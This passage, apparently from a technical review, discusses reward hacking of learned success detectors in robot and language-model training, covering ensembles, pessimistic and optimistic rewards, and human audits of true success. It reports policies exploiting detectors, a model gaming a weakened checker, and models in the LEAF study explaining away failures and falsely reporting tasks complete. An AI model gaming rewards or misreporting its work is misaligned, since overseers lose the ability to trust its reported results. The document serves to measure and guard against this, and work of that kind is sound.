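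Averaging lowered the stray high rewards in the outside room, because different models tended to produce them in different places. The experiment didn't penalize disagreement between models, so it supports averaging but doesn't test pessimism. The ensemble made almost no difference to the original policies, which had trained alongside the reward models.

Averaging works less well when the errors are similar. If ρ is the correlation between two detectors' errors, and every detector has the same error variance σ², the error variance of the average of five is

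σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/5).

The typical error falls by 55% if the errors are independent, by 23% if their correlation is 0.5, and by only 4% if it is 0.9. In the two-room world, each position had its own input to the network, so errors in unvisited positions were probably close to independent. Errors are unlikely to be this independent in detectors that judge camera images.

Singha (2026) tested a form of pessimism in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. The method gives a reward less weight when an ensemble of value functions disagrees about future reward, or when simulated human annotators disagree about the reward itself. It reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests that included grid worlds and two simulated walking robots. It kept safety violations near zero when noise was added to the annotations.

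That is a large effect, but the tasks didn't use a learned detector that judges images. The method also assumes that the reward's error stays below a bound that rises with uncertainty. A false positive shared by the whole ensemble breaks this assumption, because the error is large while the disagreement is zero.

### Evidence from language models

Tests with language models have given mixed results. According to Hahami and colleagues, Coste and colleagues found in 2024 that pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions that year, but noted that an ensemble's members can fail in the same ways. They also reported that taking the minimum of the members' scores can do worse than taking the mean if the ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

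*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compares two pessimistic rules, the minimum score and the mean minus one standard deviation, with a new method that draws several answers and, for each judge, rewards the best of them. A two-billion-parameter language model was trained on maths problems, each with eight automatic judges. A judge gave a reward of 1 if the answer matched its own target, but only six, three or one of the eight had the correct target. The new method was more robust to the faulty judges than either pessimistic rule or ordinary training.

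This is probably because both pessimistic rules penalise correct answers when some judges have the wrong target. If even one judge does, a correct answer gets a minimum score of 0, the same as nonsense. The other rule subtracts the standard deviation from the mean. If three of eight yes-or-no judges are correct, a correct answer has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48, so it scores −0.11, while an answer that every judge rejects scores 0. With such judges, this rule favours universally rejected answers over a correct one whenever at least one judge, but fewer than half, accept the correct answer.

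An ensemble of robot success detectors should rarely reject familiar successes, but it could reject unfamiliar ones. If the mug's handle points right in every training photograph of a success, only two of five detectors might accept a mug with its handle to the left. A pessimistic reward would then discourage a good way of doing the task.

In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues varied how closely a language model stayed to its reference model during an earlier round of training. They then trained each version on the average score of three reward models and measured true performance by the share of maths problems it answered correctly. The reward included no penalty for disagreement, so the experiment did not test whether pessimistic rewards cause exploitation, although the title might suggest it did.

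The measure of reward-hacking damage rose from 31.1 for the least conservative version to 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative. The reward models also disagreed slightly more about the more conservative versions' answers, even though those answers were closer to the reward models' training data. If this result holds up, starting from a cautious policy doesn't guarantee that the reward model will be reliable.

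The evidence is weak, though. With three settings, chance alone would produce this exact order one time in six. The damage measure adds up the periods in which the learned reward, relative to its starting value, was ahead of true performance. But the learned reward was behind for most of training, and in the least conservative run the gap fell to about minus three million, probably because the calculation divided by a starting accuracy near zero. The experiment is a reason to check assumptions about cautious starting policies, but it gives no evidence against a pessimistic success detector.

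### Tests on robots

Direct tests of pessimistic ensembles as rewards for robot policies are hard to find. Evidence that robot reward models share mistakes is better. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, Robometer and RoboReward-8B both scored failures involving the wrong drawer too highly, although the models come from different research groups.

If the two models' scores for the same 512 episodes were averaged, wrong-drawer failures would have a mean score of 0.78, compared with 0.56 for all episodes and 0.80 for successes. The check described earlier would still predict that training makes these failures more common. A third model, LIV, which compares an image with an instruction, also led to more wrong-object failures in some runs. Using models from different developers therefore doesn't ensure that they make different errors.

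*TOPReward* combines one vision-language model's scores from several prompts. On the recorded attempts where Robometer's AUROC was 0.930, the combined score's AUROC was 0.939 with an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.965 with a 32-billion-parameter one. The combined score ranks the attempts well, but the model may misread an image in the same way for every prompt. The test also used recorded attempts, so it can't show what a policy would learn to exploit.

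In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained robots with a reward that depends on confidence, without using an ensemble. Their model compares the robot's last few camera frames with short clips from one successful demonstration. Each clip has a progress value between 0 and 1, based on when it occurs in the demonstration. The software finds the best match and gives a reward of 1 only if the match is strong enough and shows more progress than any earlier confident match. Otherwise the reward is 0. The threshold for a strong enough match comes from comparing the demonstration with itself.

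In simulation, removing this confidence check or making it too strict led to worse policies on both tasks that Yang and colleagues tested. They also compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. The failed attempt received half as much reward as the successful one with the check, and 1.89 times as much without it.

They then trained policies on a physical two-armed robot for 90 episodes per task and tested each policy 30 times. The binary reward in the table was given only for success.

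| Task | Starting policy | Binary reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over an object | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RARM's lead on the last two tasks is too large to be chance variation between trials, but the confidence check can't be credited with all of it because RARM also differs from Robometer in most other ways. In simulation, every method received the true success signal as well as its learned reward, so none of those policies relied on the detector alone.

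The check also ties the reward to the demonstration, so a robot that folds the cloth in a different but valid order may get few confident matches and little reward. Yang and colleagues list handling different solutions as an open problem. Smaller departures from the demonstration caused fewer problems. When they moved the simulated arm by 20 cm partway through an episode, success fell from 95.6% to 48.2%, but the next-best method reached only 23.7%.

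A confidence measure doesn't help if it stays high when the camera can't see the result. In their survey of reward methods, Liang and colleagues tested 27 models on real robot videos, including some in which the camera didn't show whether the task was done. None of the models signalled that the evidence was missing. When asked to compare two moments in a video that showed nothing of the task, most still reported progress. Liang and colleagues also note that nobody has tested RARM's confidence against what the camera shows.

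### MURAL's optimistic reward

Li and colleagues designed MURAL for the opposite problem, a policy that gets too little signal to find the goal. Like VICE, it treats examples of success as positives and the policy's visited states as failures. But it gives extra reward to states where the detector is uncertain.

To score a state s, the method fits the detector twice. One fit adds s to the training data with the label "success", and the other adds it with the label "failure". Let p₁ be the probability of success that the first fit gives to s, and p₀ the probability of failure that the second fit gives to it. The reward is

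r(s) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀).

If s is unlike all the other examples, a flexible detector can fit either label easily, so p₁ and p₀ are both about 0.99 and the reward is 0.5. If s is surrounded by known failures, the detector can't easily fit the label "success". With p₁ = 0.1 and p₀ = 0.99, the reward is 0.09.

There is an exact formula for a detector that learns about each state separately and doesn't generalise between them. Suppose a state appears G times among the success examples and the policy has visited it N times. Adding one more success makes the fitted probability of success (G + 1)/(N + G + 1). Adding one more failure instead makes the fitted probability of failure (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

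r(s) = (G + 1) / (N + G + 2).

A state missing from both sets gets a reward of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 after eight visits. The policy therefore becomes less likely to return to a state it has visited often, unless that state is among the success examples. Real successes also lose reward, as in VICE. The reward for a state with 20 success examples falls from 0.95 before any visits to 0.21 after 80.

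If the network generalises, the reward depends on more than visit counts. An unvisited state that resembles the success examples gets a reward above 0.5, because the label "failure" is harder to fit there. This draws the policy towards the goal as well as new places. Li and colleagues compared this method with a version that left the success examples out of the calculation and added the result to an ordinary classifier's reward. That version did poorly, so the benefit didn't come from novelty alone.

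### The meta-learning shortcut

Fitting two networks for every state the robot visits would be far too slow, so Li and colleagues use meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new data. For each training state, they make two enlarged datasets, one with that state added again as a success and the other with it added again as a failure. They then train starting weights θ so that a single update from θ comes close to fitting any of these datasets.

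To score a new state, the software takes one step for each possible label y:

θ_y = θ − α × (gradient of the loss on the data plus the state with label y).

Here α is the step size. The software puts the resulting probabilities into the formula for r(s).

With 2,048 examples in batches of 32, only one batch in 64 would contain the added state, so its effect could easily be lost. The software therefore includes it in every batch at a reduced weight, which keeps the total loss the same but makes the result more stable. The meta-learning shortcut is several orders of magnitude faster than fitting both networks fully. Taking one step without the meta-learning gave much worse policies.

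Li and colleagues tested MURAL on seven simulated tasks: two mazes, three tasks with a robot arm, a four-legged robot in a maze, and a robot hand moving an object. MURAL learned faster than VICE and did better than methods that reward novelty without using the success examples in this way. It also matched or beat a hand-written reward based on distance to the goal. In one maze where weight decay had produced misleading peaks, VICE got stuck near the goal on the wrong side of a wall, while MURAL found the way round.

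All the detectors received positions instead of camera images, and the experiments measured task performance but didn't count false positives. The results are good evidence that optimism helps a policy find a distant goal in simulation, but not that it reduces exploitation.

### Why optimism is unsafe with a frozen detector

MURAL's reward for an unfamiliar failure falls only because the software keeps adding visited states to the failure examples and retraining the detector. If the detector is frozen, the count N never changes, so a robot that wedges the mug under its gripper for 100 steps collects 0.5 per step, or 50 in total. If N rose after every step, the total would be about 4.2.

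Reaching this state early can earn more reward than succeeding late, as in the earlier comparison of reward rules. A threshold of 0.85 would remove the reward for the wedged mug, but also most of the encouragement to explore, which was the reason for using MURAL.

Near-misses are a greater danger. Suppose nobody recorded a half-inserted memory module as a failure. It looks so much like the success examples that the detector can fit the label "success" with a probability of 0.99, but the label "failure" with only 0.4. The reward is then 0.71, well above that of a state unlike any of the examples. Retraining would correct the reward, but only after the robot had tried the half-insertion, so a physical robot trained with this kind of optimism also needs limits on force and movement.

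Pessimism suits a frozen detector better because it needs no new data. But when the detector is being retrained, pessimism makes the policy avoid uncertain states, so the software collects few examples from them and may never correct the detector where it wrongly rejects a real success.

If a person can label a few episodes, the detectors' disagreement can also help choose which ones. An episode with a high mean score and a wide spread, like the leaning mug, is worth labelling because the label will correct several detectors at once. Choosing episodes this way helped in Reddy and colleagues' experiment with the square and the trap. The person should also label some of the highest-scoring episodes regardless of spread, since a mistake that all the detectors share won't show up as disagreement.

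## Measuring the trained policy's true success

Labeling uncertain episodes can improve the detector, but it doesn't measure how often the finished policy succeeds. The detector that supplied the reward can't measure this either. Training makes high-scoring attempts more common, so the success rate it reports rises whether or not the extra successes are real.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a language model trained against a deliberately weakened checker. After 150 training steps, that checker gave the model's answers an average score of 0.940, but true reward, measured by an exact checker not used in training, had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

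A detector that accurately estimates one policy's success rate may be inaccurate for another. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of successes and 10% of failures. For a policy that succeeds 60% of the time, it would report 61%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. For a policy that succeeds 10% of the time, it would report 18.5%. Training the policy also changes the detector's error rates, so they have to be measured again on the trained policy's own attempts.

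### People, sensors and extra cameras

The first step is to write down what counts as success, which *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes doing before collecting any data. For a task that puts an object in a container, its definition requires the correct object to stay inside for a set time after release, within the deadline and without any disqualifying event. People then label synchronised video without seeing the detector's score or which method trained the policy. Hiding this information matters most in borderline cases, where a labeller who sees a score of 0.97 may be more inclined to mark the attempt as a success. The labels are not used in the reward, because a detector retrained on them would no longer be independent of the test.

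In simulation, recorded object positions can replace the labeller, as they did for the true success rates in *SOLE-R1*. On a physical robot, a switch at the bottom of a slot could show whether a memory module is fully seated, and a camera that the detector doesn't use can show what the gripper hides.

The robot's own report of whether it succeeded isn't an independent measure. In *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated arm on 40 tasks with hidden difficulties. At the end of each attempt, they had to state whether the task was complete. When a failure was hard to see, the models often mentioned something odd in their reasoning, explained it away and concluded that the task was done.

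### Which false successes the joints reveal

Robots already record their joint movements, which could serve as a second source of evidence. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) tested how many false successes this data reveals. Two simulated arms, controlled by a script, had to pass a cube between them or insert a peg into a socket. Bedi caused real failures by slightly moving and turning the objects and varying their friction. A simple check based on joint data labelled each attempt, while the simulator recorded the true outcome.

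Bedi kept only attempts that the simple check had accepted, 500 per task, and trained two detectors to find the false successes among them. One detector used 39 summaries of joint velocity, and the other used only the object's position and apparent size in the final camera image. The percentages come from 150 held-out attempts per task.

| | Cube transfer | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|
| False successes among the 500 | 238 | 159 |
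| False successes caught from joint data | 97% | 65% |
| False successes caught from the image | 99% | 94% |
| Real successes wrongly rejected, joint data | 3% | 19% |
| Real successes wrongly rejected, image | 1% | 1% |

Most failed transfers were detectable from joint data because they changed the load on the arm. A badly placed peg affected the joint data less, so the image was much more useful for detecting it.

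Even so, the joint-data results are probably too optimistic. In the first 100 steps of the cube task, the average velocity measure differed by only about 0.001 between real and false successes. The simulation had no sensor noise, and a real robot's noise would hide a difference that small. The script also steered towards the peg's true position, so the arm's path partly reflected how Bedi had moved the peg rather than how the attempt ended. The study covers only two tasks with one random seed, but it gives good reason not to rely on joint data alone when an object can end up in the wrong place without disturbing the arm.

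### How accurate is a second detector?

A separately trained detector can score every test episode with little compute. One open example is RoboJev, a 27-billion-parameter model that Chen released in October 2026. It receives the instruction, ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from each of any other cameras. It scores an attempt in about a quarter of a second on one H100, a data-centre chip.

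Chen tested it on recordings of the SO-101, a low-cost arm that appears in its training data, and on attempts from eight combinations of laboratory, robot and scene that are not in that data. The table gives balanced accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol received only four frames, while Robometer received the whole video.

| Test | Attempts | RoboJev | Same model before robot training | GPT-6.1 Sol | Robometer-4B |
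|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, all tasks | 268 | 95.2% | 88.1% | 92.8% | 67.7% |
| SO-101, two tasks left out of robot training | 80 | 92.5% | 91.3% | 96.3% | Not given |
| Unseen laboratories and robots | 459 | 78.2% | 79.4% | 79.1% | 59.8% |

The robot training helped on the familiar arm but not elsewhere. Chen had looked at the test sets while developing the model, so even these results may be slightly inflated. A detector that correctly labelled 78% of successes and 78% of failures on a new robot would give a success rate of 63% for a policy whose true rate was 72.5%, and 33% for one whose true rate was 20%, so someone would need to check its figures by hand too.

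Some videos don't show clearly whether an attempt succeeded. Chen had one person label 200 videos from public datasets, and 65 were too unclear to judge. RoboJev was right on 93.3% of the other 135, but that figure excludes the unclear videos, where a confident answer would be least justified.

### When two detectors share their errors

A second detector is useful only if it rejects the failures that the first one accepts. Detectors trained on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes, as the members of an ensemble do, and using the same camera or labels can also cause this. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol supplied labels for about 10,000 of RoboJev's training episodes, so their agreement with RoboJev is weaker evidence than it looks.

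Shared errors can greatly reduce the value of adding judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten language-model judges gave only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't remove the shared errors. The effective number of judges is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.39 for nine judges, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Independent judges would almost never all be wrong together.

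Robot success detectors share fewer of their errors on ordinary recordings. Navasardyan and colleagues compared 13 detectors in pairs. Of the attempts that at least one detector in a pair got wrong, both got 28% wrong on average. Yet a majority vote of the three best detectors reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best detector alone. On assembly tasks, the vote reached only 0.55.

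An average over ordinary recordings can also miss the shared errors that matter after training, when the policy's failures are concentrated where the first detector is wrong. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer and RoboReward-8B both overrated opening the wrong drawer, so neither would be reliable for evaluating a policy trained on the other. A direct test is to run the second detector on attempts that the first detector accepted but people have confirmed were failures. If it accepts six out of eight, its agreement with the first detector is little evidence that the policy succeeded.

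### The audit

Suppose the training detector reports success in 90% of several hundred test episodes. Someone draws a random sample of 40 reported successes and another of 20 reported failures, mixes them and gives them to a person who doesn't know the scores. The person finds that 8 of the 40 reported successes are false and 1 of the 20 reported failures is a real success. The estimated true success rate is

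0.9 × 32/40 + 0.1 × 1/20 = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 72.5%.

The weights are necessary because reported failures are a third of the sample but only a tenth of the episodes. Without them, the estimated success rate would be 33 successes out of 60 labels, or 55%.

With so few labels, the 95% interval runs from about 60% to a little over 80%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the reported successes, so extra labels help most there. Checking 160 of them instead of 40 would roughly halve the interval's width. A plain random sample of 60 episodes would be about as precise as the split sample here, but it would contain only about six reported failures and so reveal little about false negatives.

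Measuring the success rate requires a random sample of episodes. Reviewing only the highest-scoring ones is a good way to find false positives to retrain on, but it can't show how often the policy succeeds.

If a person checks 30 reported successes and finds no errors, up to about 10% of reported successes could still be false, at 95% confidence. With a false share of 10%, a check of 30 would find no errors 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number checked, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 checks without an error.

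If the labeller can't tell whether some episodes succeeded, one can calculate the success rate twice, counting them first as failures and then as successes. If 4 of the 32 confirmed successes had been unclear instead, the estimate would be between 63.5% and 72.5%. A second labeller can show how often people disagree about the other episodes.

### Repeating the audit during training

To show whether training created the false successes, one also needs to audit the starting policy and repeat the audit at regular intervals. The audit of the starting policy can reuse the labels from the check before training. In this example, each audit covers 40 reported successes and 20 reported failures, and in every audit 1 of the 20 reported failures is a real success.

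| Point in training | Reported success | False among 40 reported successes | Estimated true success | Share of real failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 10 | 19% | 6% |
| Middle | 60% | 4 | 56% | 14% |
| End | 90% | 8 | 72.5% | 65% |

The last column is false successes divided by all real failures. At the end, false successes are 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of episodes and real failures are 27.5%, so the detector accepts 65% of failures. The policy is therefore exploiting the detector, even though true success has risen a great deal and a smaller share of the reported successes is false than at the start.

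The gap between reported and true success grows from 1 point to 17.5. If p is the true success rate, t the share of successes the detector accepts and f the share of failures it accepts, the gap is

f − p(1 − t + f).

With fixed error rates, the gap shrinks as the policy improves, so if it widens while true success rises, the error rates have changed. A rise in f, the share of failures accepted, points to exploitation. If true success is falling, the gap can widen even with fixed error rates, so detecting exploitation also requires checking f. Whether or not f has risen, a fall in true success is a reason to stop and return to an earlier version of the policy.

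A widening gap between the training judge's scores and another judge's is better evidence of reward hacking than a large but constant gap, which may only mean that one judge is stricter. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores a language model every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and treats only divergence between the two sets of scores as a sign of reward hacking.

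*SeekJudge* (2026) compared judges used to train computer-use agents with a rule-based check. Over 75 training steps, the success rate measured by CUAJudge rose 25.0 points more than the rate measured by the rule-based check. The difference was 4.2 points for SeekJudge's own judge and 2.9 for OS-Themis. This last judge's rate stayed below the rule-based rate throughout, but the rule-based check did not confirm 2.9 points of the 7.9-point rise in OS-Themis's rate.

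Wan and colleagues suggest reporting the ratio of the independently measured gain to the gain measured by the training detector. In the table, this is (72.5 − 19) / (90 − 20), or 0.76, so about three quarters of the reported improvement is real. They recommend making the independent measurement with a panel of detectors that weren't used to train the policy. Such a panel can share errors with the training detector, so a small human audit is still needed. If the audits are also used to choose the best version of the policy, the final figure should come from new episodes, because the chosen version may have scored best partly by luck.

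### Checking by action

Some failures aren't visible in any image. For example, a closed door may be unlocked, and a loose screw can look tight. In *Training Robots to Evaluate Robots*, Huang, Hu and Jayaraman (2022) taught robots to detect such failures by physically interacting with the result.

They first trained a task policy and an image classifier with VICE. They then trained a checking policy on a mixture of real successes and the task policy's outcomes. It learned actions that let the classifier tell the two apart afterwards. For example, it pulled on a door, which opened if it wasn't locked. Finally, they trained the task policy again with a large extra reward based on the classifier's score after the check.

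The checking policy also learned to nudge a tower of three identical-looking blocks, one much heavier than the others. It learned to use a physical robot to turn a valve backwards to see whether the valve was tight. The door and blocks were simulated. Huang and colleagues measured the success rates from the true state.

| | Lock a door | Stack blocks | Tighten a valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with VICE alone | 3% | 31% | 2% |
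| Trained with the learned check | 64% | 85% | 82% |
| Same, with checks and retries during use | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| Trained on the true reward | 71% | 96% | 87% |
| Accuracy of the check | 99% | 85% | 98% |

The third row shows a further use of the check, in which the robot tested its work after each attempt and tried again if the test failed, up to ten times. This helped most with the door, where the policy otherwise tended not to stop turning the latch at the right time.

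The main drawback is that the robot needs real finished objects to practise on instead of photographs. One tightened valve was enough because checking didn't damage it, and the door needed 110 examples. The blocks needed about 7,000 because even a well-built tower often fell when the robot poked it. Training the valve policy took about ten hours on the physical robot. For an audit, a person can design the check by hand instead of training a checking policy. A hand-written check was also good enough to train a policy that tightened the valve 85% of the time. If a check might undo a success, the robot should record the scene first.

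A policy trained on such a check could exploit it too. The checking policy learned only from real successes and the first policy's failures, and the published method doesn't retrain it on later failures. A new policy might jam the door so it resists a pull without being locked, or tighten a screw at an angle so it won't turn back. These false successes are harder to produce than a misleading camera image because the object has to withstand a real force. True success rates were high, so exploitation didn't prevent learning in these experiments, but Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the final policies' failures passed the check. If pulling on the door supplies the reward, the audit should therefore use a different check, such as looking at the latch from behind.
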